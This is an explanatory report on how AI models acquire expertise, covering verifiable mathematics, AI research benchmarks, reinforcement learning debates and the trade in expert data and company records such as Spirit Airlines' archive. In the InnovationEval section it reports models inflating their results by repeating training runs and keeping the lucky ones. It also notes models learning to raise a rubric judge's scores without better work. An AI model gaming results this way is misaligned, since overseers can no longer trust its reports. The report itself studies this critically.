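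Every Tier 4 problem already had a solution, so the models may have been recombining published methods. That explanation is less plausible for problems nobody had solved. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it also announced two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. In November 2026, AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed that had been unproven since 1859. The proof came from Anthropic's Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, according to a brief mention by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

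Mathematics suits trial and checking for two reasons. First, mathematicians publish their theorems and proofs, so a model can learn nearly all the prior knowledge it needs from public text, and no firm holds a private archive of measurements that new proofs depend on. Second, a program such as Lean can check proofs mechanically, accepting a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved. A person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the program can check the rest.

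Automatic checking makes even a low success rate useful. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models up to $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. Bloom, a mathematician who knows the list well, had estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. The whole attempt cost at most $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Lean could reject the failures without using a mathematician's time. A 3 percent success rate would be close to useless if each failure had required a fatigue test on a printed bracket.

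However, easy verification is not always enough for rapid progress. *Q* (2026), an August comparison of public discovery rates, found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat. The discovery of optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically, although a computer can easily time an algorithm. The comparison predates the autumn's mathematics results and excludes anything AI companies have not made public.

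### Matching an unseen training method

AI research is a harder test because its experiments run on computers but take hours or days. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen SDPO, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

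On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it slowed training considerably. With equal training time, and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement, the figure was 15 percent. For example, if the existing method scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, Sol's method would score 61.5. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

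Both models also reported inflated results after repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Training results vary by chance, so even if a method is useless, the best of several runs can make it look effective. If the results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight runs will score about 1.4 points above average. A numerical score is therefore a much weaker verifier than Lean, and a person had to read the records to find out what the models had actually achieved.

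The next results help separate missing knowledge from poor execution. Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, apparently from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

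Supplying the paper would have been enough if missing knowledge were the only obstacle, so at least part of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the idea, which includes getting the details right and telling a bad idea from a faulty implementation. Knowledge probably did help, since Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memory, though Astra is also a stronger model than Sol. This is a single method, and the balance could differ for others, but it suggests that a model could fail to use a firm's unpublished methods well even if the firm supplied them. Models are getting better at execution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

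### Research without a score to improve

InnovationEval gave the models a number to raise, but much research begins with a question and no agreed measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional processors for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

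The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents also began with hypotheses much like those the authors had tried, so a lack of published knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They dropped their best ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When criticised, they added caveats to their claims instead of changing the experiment.

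AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. If models judge research better than they do it, developers could use them as verifiers and train agents on their verdicts. The agents never recommended accepting a draft when they reviewed their own work, but Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents recognised poor work or would have rejected anything, since both papers were poor. One of the outside AI reviewing tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

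Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. It is also unclear how models could learn the missing judgement. A laboratory's private records might help, since they show more of the ideas that researchers abandoned. Practice on long research projects might also help, if someone can build a reliable verifier for them, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

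### Learning on the job

Silver and Sutton imagine agents that keep learning while they work. Today's models usually have fixed parameters once they are in use, so what they learn on a job has to go into notes or the text they are currently reading. Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures how well a model learns this way by having it repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. A playthrough has 21 possible objectives, and only the last few playthroughs count towards the score.

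Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. In the game, fatigue uses up a player's cards and ends the day early. Random play adds 3.5 points of fatigue a round and expert play about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1. The models also tried few of the possible decks, although most playthroughs were free practice. With a guide written by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so here too they made limited use of knowledge they were given. A more detailed guide later helped more.

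That result lasted less than three months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on one of the benchmark's creators. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card because it let players skip most of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

Models have since improved with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one setting, and that other leading models gained two or three. The best models now score above the median person on average. An outside audit criticised how the test handles memory and notes, so the test may still understate what models can learn.

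ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. It scored 62.7 percent overall with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it write and run its own tools. Current models can therefore learn quickly when every action gets an immediate response. But an engineer may wait days to learn whether a change to the laser speed helped.

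### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model learned in pretraining. It can fill some of the gaps left by the pretraining data if it creates new abilities, but if it only makes existing abilities more reliable, those gaps will remain however long the model practises.

OpenAI's chief scientist leans towards the view that trial and checking draws out abilities a model already has. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that the other techniques are mostly "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. As evidence, he points to OpenAI's attempts at open mathematics problems. OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for over a year. Solutions began to arrive one after another only after it switched to a model that was better at prediction, according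 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (published as thezvi), he notes that OpenAI's models barely improved at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period must then have come from later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before answering. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without improving their prediction scores. Both readings can be right if good pretraining makes later practice more productive.

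Experiments on smaller models address the question more directly. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

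Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving problem A and a 1 percent chance of solving problem B, and training raises its chance on A to 90 percent but cuts its chance on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

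Some of the original models' successes could be lucky guesses, since an AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports the sharpening view. Rewarding one mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something already in the model. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families.

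*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) is the main counterexample. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps, longer than in most such studies, on tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original failed no matter how many times it tried. It improved least where the original was already strong, which may explain why studies focused on mathematics find few new abilities.

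A more controlled experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to have it practise combining two at a time. The model learned to combine more than two, which it had never practised. It could also transfer this skill to a different task, but only if it already knew that task's basic operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reached a similar conclusion by controlling all the data used to pretrain small models. Reinforcement learning extended the models' abilities when the practice problems were slightly harder than they could already solve, and the gains carried over to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of it.

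These experiments suggest that practice can build new skills out of old ones, but only if the model already has skills to build on. None of them used a model close to the size of GPT-6 Astra, whose far broader pretraining gives it more skills to combine. A model that knows the physics of melting metal could practise planning the engine bracket's print in a simulator until it does so better than any engineer. It could not learn from this practice that one supplier's powder contains an unusual impurity, unless the simulator already included it.

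### Cheap checks and slow ones

The cost of checking an attempt differs enormously between fields. The times in this table are rough.

| Field | How to check an attempt | Time per check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Software | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
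| Digital circuits | Simulation | Minutes to days | Bugs that no test input triggers |
| AI training methods | Training run | Hours to days | Luck between runs |
| Metal parts | Fatigue test | Days or longer | Years of heat, corrosion and wear |
| New medicines | Human trials | Years | Rare side effects |
| Business advice, research judgement | Opinion of a person or model | Minutes to days | Good arguments for bad conclusions |

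A thousand updates with eight attempts each require 8,000 checks, and real training runs often use many more attempts. If checking a proof takes a minute, a thousand computers can finish in eight minutes. A test rig that breaks five brackets a week would need about 31 years. A hundred rigs could finish in 16 weeks, but someone would have to pay for the rigs and print 8,000 brackets. Engineering and medicine will therefore depend on simulations for most of the practice, with physical tests to correct them, and progress will be slowest where the simulations are poor.

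When work can only be judged by opinion, checking is fairly quick, especially if a model does it, but the model in training can learn to please the judge. Scale Labs reports that when a model trains against a judge with a written list of criteria, the judge's scores can keep rising while the true quality of the work falls. Everyday office work often lacks a better check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee when tested on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

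Private records are most valuable where new checks are slow, because they contain the results of past checks. An engine maker with 10,000 reports of bracket tests could have a model predict how each bracket failed and mark all the answers the same day, without breaking more parts. The firm can't use the reports to mark predictions about a design that nobody has tested. It could train a second model on them to estimate how such a design would perform, but a model trained against those estimates would tend to find designs for which they are wrong.

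## How AI companies buy expertise and company records

When no program can check a piece of work, an AI company can pay experts in the field to write down what good work looks like. Suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Micro1 recruit doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to do this. Some of them now also build training environments and buy other firms' internal records.

### Experts' answers and rubrics

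Micro1's experts write examples, review a model's answers and correct its mistakes, according to *Meet Ali Ansari*, Business Today's profile of the company's founder. AI companies also hire experts for their own projects. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The work, known as Project Mercury, covered deals such as stock-market listings and restructurings.

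A model learns from an expert's worked solution much as it learns from any other text. If the model has already seen many solutions of that kind, a more careful one improves the quality of the training data. Project Mercury probably also broadens its coverage, because it can show how a banker builds a spreadsheet, which is one of the gaps Forethought describes.

Experts also write marking schemes, called rubrics. Suppose a banker writes a task about valuing a company, with a rubric worth 10 points: 4 for a sound cash-flow forecast, 3 for a defensible discount rate and 3 for explaining what would change the answer. During reinforcement learning, a second model marks each attempt against the rubric, so an attempt with a good forecast and rate but no explanation scores 7.

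A worked solution gives the model one example, while a rubric can be used to grade thousands of its attempts. If a task and its rubric take four hours to write, they cost $600 at Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, and 10,000 of them cost $6 million. But Scale Labs found that a model can learn to raise its scores without doing better work.

Tasks that experts invent also tend to be too tidy. Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026) reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told WIRED that AI companies were dissatisfied with such tasks because the tasks did not capture the disorder of a real firm. Foody has an interest in this argument, since Mercor also deals in real records. But the virology test's ready-made questions had the same limitation.

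### Simulated workplaces

A training environment for office work contains copies of the programs that staff use, some files and messages, a task and a verifier. An agent might have to find out why a firm paid an invoice twice and recover the money. The verifier can check the accounts at the end without judging each step. Such environments mainly address gaps in coverage, because public text seldom shows someone working through a task across several programs. Drawing on reporting by Forbes, Jacobs writes in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments.

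Suppliers can invent files and messages or take them from a real firm. Micro1 gets data from real firms in three ways, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a Business Insider report. It licenses a firm's records and passes them on after removing sensitive details. It lends a firm an unfinished AI agent and collects the staff's feedback. It also supplies simulations built from a firm's data as it stood on a chosen date, so a model has to work with the information the staff had at the time.

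Freezing the data can provide both the setting for a task and the verifier that checks the answer. Suppose the engine maker's files stop on the day before its engineers discovered why a batch of brackets cracked. An agent searches the messages, powder certificates and machine logs and names a cause, and the verifier compares its answer with the engineers' later report. Reilly and colleagues built their biology test in a similar way.

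This works less well when the records contain a decision instead of an answer. If a manager delayed a shipment, the files show what happened after the delay, but not what would have happened without it. A verifier that rewards agreement with the manager would teach the model the manager's mistakes as well as their skill.

### Prices for company records

In October 2026, Micro1 said it would spend $1 billion over 12 months to buy and license company data, with financing from Citi and Hercules Capital. Firms keep ownership of their data and can review samples before Micro1 uses them, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). If each firm gets $100,000 to $2 million, as Inc. Russia reports, $1 billion would pay for data from 500 to 10,000 firms.

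According to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, a failed company's data has no reliable average price because the public figures mix completed deals with offers and advertised rates. Most of the figures also come from people who profit from the trade. Strangers emailed WIRED's Steven Levy several offers for the magazine's records. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the senders described public data as exhausted, and one claimed that AI companies were spending more than $45 billion on private data. Anthropic told WIRED that a large market exists but that Anthropic doesn't buy workflows from active companies like the magazine.

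| Records | Price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code of failed start-ups, bought by the supplier Turing | Tens of thousands of dollars on average | Turing's account of 5 to 10 purchases (Shao) |
| Records of failed start-ups, sold through SimpleClosure | $10,000 to $100,000 | Nearly 100 deals in a year (Jacobs) |
| Records of live firms, bought by Micro1 | $100,000 to $2 million | Micro1's own range (Inc. Russia) |
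| Records of live firms, brokers' emails to WIRED | $350,000 to $2 million | Unsolicited offers (Newsroom America) |
| Spirit Airlines' archive, bought by Google | $10 million | Sale with court approval |

SimpleClosure helps start-ups wind down, so it can easily offer their records for sale at the same time. One client, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of messages, emails and work tickets, according to a Forbes extract in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Even if each of SimpleClosure's deals had reached $100,000, their total cost would have been no more than Google paid for Spirit's records.

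### Spirit Airlines

Spirit, an American budget airline, stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the auction for Spirit's internal data with a bid of $10 million, beating Mercor's $7.5 million. Micro1 then offered $12.5 million. The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. A federal bankruptcy judge approved the sale to Google on 17 November, as Smalley reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026).

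The package Spirit put up for sale also included software and records of flights, maintenance tasks and fares. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* reports that a process described in a court filing should preserve links between the records that remain. If a mechanic finds a fault, for example, one system records the repair, a dispatcher messages a colleague about a replacement aircraft, and another system changes the schedule. The links let a model follow the event from the fault to the new departure time, rather than process the three records as unrelated text.

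Those links appear to be much of what buyers pay for. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work*, a commentary on the trade, cites Micro1's chief revenue officer, who told Business Insider that if a firm won't sell its messages, email or customer records, the rest of its data is worth less.

Maintenance records could also help with engineering. An engine maker may refuse to release its inspection reports, but the airlines that fly its engines keep their own records of which parts wore out and when. If the data Google receives includes such records, Google will have bought some evidence from years of use without asking a manufacturer. But an airline's record may show only that a mechanic replaced a bracket, not why the bracket cracked.

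### The size of the market

International Business Times UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that the research firm Gartner forecast in September 2026 that worldwide spending on AI data would reach $6.48 billion in 2027. Gartner put the previous year's spending at less than $1 billion, according to Inc. Russia. Micro1's chief executive, Ali Ansari, estimates that AI companies, other businesses and robotics firms already pay $40 billion to $50 billion a year, and predicts that this will rise to more than $1 trillion a year within two to four years. Infobae notes that WIRED could not verify his current figure.

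Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that by the summer of 2026 annualized gross revenue was $2 billion at Mercor, more than $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at Micro1. Together these come to about $3.5 billion, which suggests a market of several billion dollars. Ansari's estimate would require more than ten times as much, so he may be counting much other spending. Gartner's figure for 2025 looks low by comparison, perhaps because it counts only some kinds of data or because the market grew very quickly.

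Most of that $3.5 billion probably pays for experts' time. The trade in records is smaller but growing. Protege, a data broker, says its volume rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *İnternette veri tükendi, yapay zekâ e-postalara yöneldi*. Micro1 told the bankruptcy court that it had completed more than 50 data transactions in 45 days, but did not disclose the sellers or prices.

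Another of micro1's claims is hard to reconcile with its prices. *Enterprise Data Partnership*, a micro1 page that recruits sellers, advertises more than 100 partner firms and more than $200 million "generated for partners". If there are only slightly more than 100 partners, that is nearly $2 million each, at the top of micro1's price range. The total may include other payments, or the number of partners may be out of date.

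### Which skills the records cover

The same page is aimed at firms with 30 to 200 employees, plenty of documentation and tasks that staff perform repeatedly. Its examples include consultancies, recruiters, financial firms and legal departments. micro1's *Monetize your company's operational data* lists accounts, contracts, support tickets, sales records, logistics and software documentation among the data the company wants. Buyers especially want legal and accounting records because they expect to automate much of the work in those fields, according to Realtid's *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*.

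None of the listed examples is a test of a physical product, so the market does more to fill gaps in office work than in engineering design. Some buyers are turning to other trades, however. In June, Micro1 offered to pay the head of a heating and air-conditioning firm in Michigan while he learned to use AI in his business, as Palazzolo reports in *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*. A firm like that could supply data on fault-finding and repairs that its technicians would never have published.

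Small firms often have too little data to interest a broker. *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (Small, 2026) cites Ansari's claim that about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore selling their data, but adds that smaller ones rarely qualify. A specialist workshop with ten employees may have more unusual expertise than a recruiter with a hundred, but record much less of it in messages and documents.

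### Learning from users and staff

AI companies also learn from the people who use their products. Whether a programmer keeps, edits or discards a model's code indicates how good the code was. These signals improve models at tasks people already give them, and a correction can also add knowledge the model lacked. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic trained on conversations from personal accounts unless users opted out, but excluded business accounts by default. Their training therefore missed many of the conversations most likely to involve specialised work.

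AI companies can also collect data from their own staff. Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens. A model can learn from such recordings by predicting the next click from the current screen. The recordings also capture habits that nobody writes down, such as which file an experienced analyst opens first.

More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the mandatory tracking. Meta responded by adding a button that paused it for 30 minutes and exempting a small group of staff. *Don't Forget, You Have No Privacy at Work* reports that Meta suspended the programme in June after employees across the company were able to see the collected data, which reportedly included recordings of private conversations and performance records.

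SpaceX, which also owns xAI, told its staff in August that it would train the Grok models on their data. That could matter more for engineering than all the office email being bought and sold. SpaceX has printed rocket-engine chambers from Inconel, so its files should contain the kind of failures and revisions that the engineer with the bracket needs, and xAI doesn't have to persuade another engine maker to sell such records. The accounts of the announcement don't specify which data Grok will learn from, and American export rules on rocket technology may exclude some of it.

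### Objections from the people in the records

A company can usually read its employees' work messages, but employees who agreed to that may not have agreed to let it sell the messages. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, calls this an "ethically gray area", according to International Business Times UK. Employees seldom get a share of the money. Some offers give managers only 48 hours to decide.

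Spirit Airlines employees changed the terms of the company's data sale to Google. Hong (2026) reported in Fortune that the flight attendants' union argued the privacy protections were "consumer-facing", while much of the data concerned staff. A privacy ombudsman recommended excluding the personal information of 97 million customers, according to CNA's *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*. After 121 members of Congress criticised the sale, Google agreed to leave out employees' medical information, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. The union withdrew its objection on condition that the court order included these protections.

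Excluding safety and disciplinary records protects the people in them, but it also removes lessons a model could have learned. These records may include some of the clearest accounts of how a job went wrong. The dispute delayed approval by three months, though it did not stop the sale.

Anonymising emails is harder than anonymising a customer database, because people mention medical appointments and family problems while discussing work. A seller can replace each person's name with a single code used throughout the archive, which keeps the links between records. But if "Employee 4,817" runs the Detroit office and takes leave in March, a former colleague may know who it is. Using a new code in every message would be safer, but would make it impossible to follow one person's work. Small reports that Ansari admits anonymisation is not foolproof.

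Some sellers don't own what they offer. One group tried to sell a large company's code for millions of dollars to Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at Surge AI. He concluded that the group didn't have the rights to it. Even a legitimate seller may hold contracts and designs that belong to its customers. Micro1 may rewrite records so that they keep the pattern of the work but are less closely tied to the original. That can help with office tasks, where the buyer wants the pattern. For the engine bracket, the powder supplier, machine and temperature are confidential, but they are also what a model would need to learn, so a rewrite that hid them would remove most of the value.

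Other firms refuse to sell their records. Warmly, a start-up that the software company HubSpot acquired, turned down four offers of up to $300,000 for its meeting notes and emails, according to DonanımHaber. Software providers can also block access to company records. Slack stopped other software firms from searching or storing its customers' messages even with the customers' permission, as McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*.

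Smaller businesses willing to sell their records are easy to find. The recruitment firm VanHack sold Micro1 its Slack messages, documents and customer records. The offer was so high that VanHack's head, Ilya Brotzky, first thought it was a joke. Inc. Russia reports that Brotzky said the extra income had made staff more confident in the company. The head of a marketing agency that also sold its data said he had told his team about the deal and heard no complaints. Both accounts of how staff reacted come from the company heads who made the sales, not from employees.

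### Data and computing budgets

AI companies spend far less on data than on computing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $300 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres, while Gartner puts that year's spending on AI data at under $1 billion. Some analysts expect data to eventually cost as much as computing, according to Inc. Russia.

Data look cheap partly because AI companies have not paid most of the people who wrote their training text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates that paying people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch, even at low wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

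No company could afford to replace the text on the internet by paying people to write more. Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens are about 22 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour for $10 an hour, that much text would cost roughly $220 billion, more than thirty times Gartner's forecast for the whole data market in 2027.

Company records cost much less than expert writing, but they don't supply enough text either. At 200 tokens per email and 20 per message, Spirit's archive would contain about 30 billion tokens, a thousandth of Microsoft's total. Google paid about 33 cents per thousand tokens, while a banker who earns $150 an hour and writes 1,000 words in that time costs more than $100 per thousand. Buyers would hardly pay that much for expert writing if they only wanted more text, so they probably want quality and coverage.

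### What buyers expect and what they have measured

The bids for Spirit's records show that at least three companies expected them to be useful or easy to resell, but not that the records improved a model. Mercor and Micro1 can profit from records that an AI company wants to try, even if the records don't help. Google can also afford to buy records that may not help. For comparison, Grok 4's training run would have cost about $700 million, about 70 times the price of Spirit's archive, if each processor did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rented for $2 an hour.

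A low price for company records doesn't prove that they are unimportant. If thousands of firms have similar emails, a buyer will pay little for any one archive, even if it needs at least one. Suppliers can also sell the same data to several AI companies, so one willing seller may supply the whole industry. Neither point applies to an engine maker whose tests nobody else has run. The prices of office records are therefore a poor guide to what those tests would cost or how much they would help.

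The NVIDIA and OpenFold3 experiments provide stronger evidence that private records are valuable, but they tested each model on problems from the same firms that had supplied the records. The market depends on records from one airline or recruiter helping a model work at a different company, which is harder. Micro1's sales pages list prices for such records but include no measurements of how much they improve a model.

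A useful test would train two copies of the same model, one in environments built from real company records and the other in environments invented by experts, with equal spending on data and computing. Both would then do the same work at firms that had not sold their records, and specialists would mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the first model did better, the difference would show how much the real records added.

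## Why owners withhold data and on what terms they release it

A firm's records are hard to sell because nobody can find out how much they would improve a model without first using them in one. Arrow (1962) described the general problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

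Sellers, by contrast, worry about copying. Arrow points out that any one buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. The law offers only partial protection, because firms reveal information by using it and staff take it with them when they change jobs. Arrow gives the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who relied on that property, as well as any inventor whom the discovery prompted to test related metals. Arrow thought patent law would have to be unimaginably complex to achieve this. A model trained on an engine maker's alloy tests could give thousands of users hints about which metals to try without showing anyone the tests.

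Arrow adds that buyers who can't inspect information may offer the average value for its type. Suppose ten firms' archives look alike from outside. Nine would be worth $100,000 each to an AI company, and the tenth, which explains why brackets crack, would be worth $10 million. The average is about $1.1 million. If the AI company offers that much for each, the nine ordinary firms accept and the tenth refuses. A buyer who expects this will offer only $100,000. Many archives can therefore be sold while the most valuable ones are withheld.

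Buyers can reduce the problem by testing a sample. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes training small models on part of a dataset, measuring the improvement and extrapolating to a large model and the full dataset. The extrapolation could mislead a buyer. In NVIDIA's experiment, the company's design records greatly improved a small model's ability to write circuit code but did little for the largest one. The paper also lists the unsolved problem, much like Arrow's, of how to describe a dataset without giving away so much that the buyer no longer needs it.

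An AI agent could make inspection safer because, unlike a human inspector, it can be made to forget what it has read. It could examine the archive on a locked-down computer and report only an estimate of the archive's value, and the owner would then erase its memory. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, envisions agents that hold private information and negotiate for the people they represent, but this is a research goal and no such market operates yet.

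### Why one owner's secret is everyone's loss

An engine maker can put a kilogram of nickel alloy into only one part, but any number of firms can learn from the same test report. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data nonrival for this reason and argue that society gains when many firms use it at once. For example, software that diagnoses skin cancer would work better if its developers could train it on images from every hospital instead of one hospital network. But a hospital that sells its images receives only the sale price, not the benefit to other hospitals' patients, and the sale may help a competitor.

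In their model, firms earn money by selling data, but each sale makes it more likely that a competitor will displace them. A numerical example in the 2019 version of the paper assumes that a firm selling all its data would face a 20 percent chance of displacement each year. Jones and Tonetti compare three outcomes:

| Who decides | Share of data sold or shared | Yearly chance of displacement |
|---|---|---|
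| A planner who wants the best result for society | 56% | 6.4% |
| Customers who own the data about themselves | 49% | 4.8% |
| Firms that own the data | 13% | 0.3% |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, when firms own the data, people are as badly off as if they had lost 7.5 percent of their consumption under the planner's arrangement. Jones and Tonetti chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe a real economy, so the direction of the result matters more than its size. Firms in the model hoard data because they bear the whole risk of displacement but receive only part of the benefit of sharing.

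In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti propose giving customers the rights to data about their own use of a product. They expect that a carmaker would then charge more for its cars, but drivers could earn fees by selling their data to several firms. Airlines, the customers for jet engines, have little reason to protect their engine suppliers from competition, so they might gladly sell their maintenance records unless a contract forbids it. Customer rights would not release data from an engine maker's own fatigue tests, because no customer took part in them.

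Data are also easier to keep from competitors than ideas. Jones and Tonetti note that ideas spread as engineers change jobs, while a firm can encrypt a large dataset and monitor who copies it. An AI company may therefore find it easier to hire the engineers who ran the tests than to obtain the 10,000 reports.

In their IFP essay, Trask and Strahm argue that firms hoard data because selling it means selling a copy. Each sale increases the supply, lowers the price and makes the customer a potential competitor for the next sale. A copy also has many uses, so a seller who charges for one gives away the others. Maintenance records, for example, could help an airline stock spare parts, help an engineer redesign a bracket or help train a model. An AI company is an unusually dangerous customer because it can profit by selling answers based on the data without reselling the data itself.

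Firms that merge can pool their data without helping a competitor. Jones and Tonetti's model predicts strong pressure to merge for this reason, and Prometheus's plan to buy manufacturers fits that prediction.

### The price of a valuable secret

Suppose an engine maker's secret printing process adds $50 million a year to its profits. All the figures in this example are invented. The firm values later profits less than immediate ones and discounts them at 10 percent a year. If the advantage lasts indefinitely, it is worth:

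$50 million / 0.10 = $500 million

If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a rival will discover the process independently, the firm should divide by about 0.20 instead, which gives $250 million. Both figures are far above the reported prices for company records, which are mostly below $2 million.

By the same calculation, an owner who would accept $2 million must expect the sale to reduce profits by less than $200,000 a year. The records now on sale, such as old emails and support tickets, therefore probably do little harm when released. A failed company has no future profits to protect, which helps explain why closed start-ups and a bankrupt airline sell their data readily. Their sales are weak evidence that an engine maker would sell the process that keeps it ahead of competitors.

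The engine maker's minimum price could be lower than $500 million, though, because a rival that learned the process from an AI model would still need printers, safety approvals and customers. If the engine maker expected to lose only a fifth of its advantage, it should accept anything above $100 million. It might also license the process for uses outside aviation and lose almost nothing.

### When a rival might sell first

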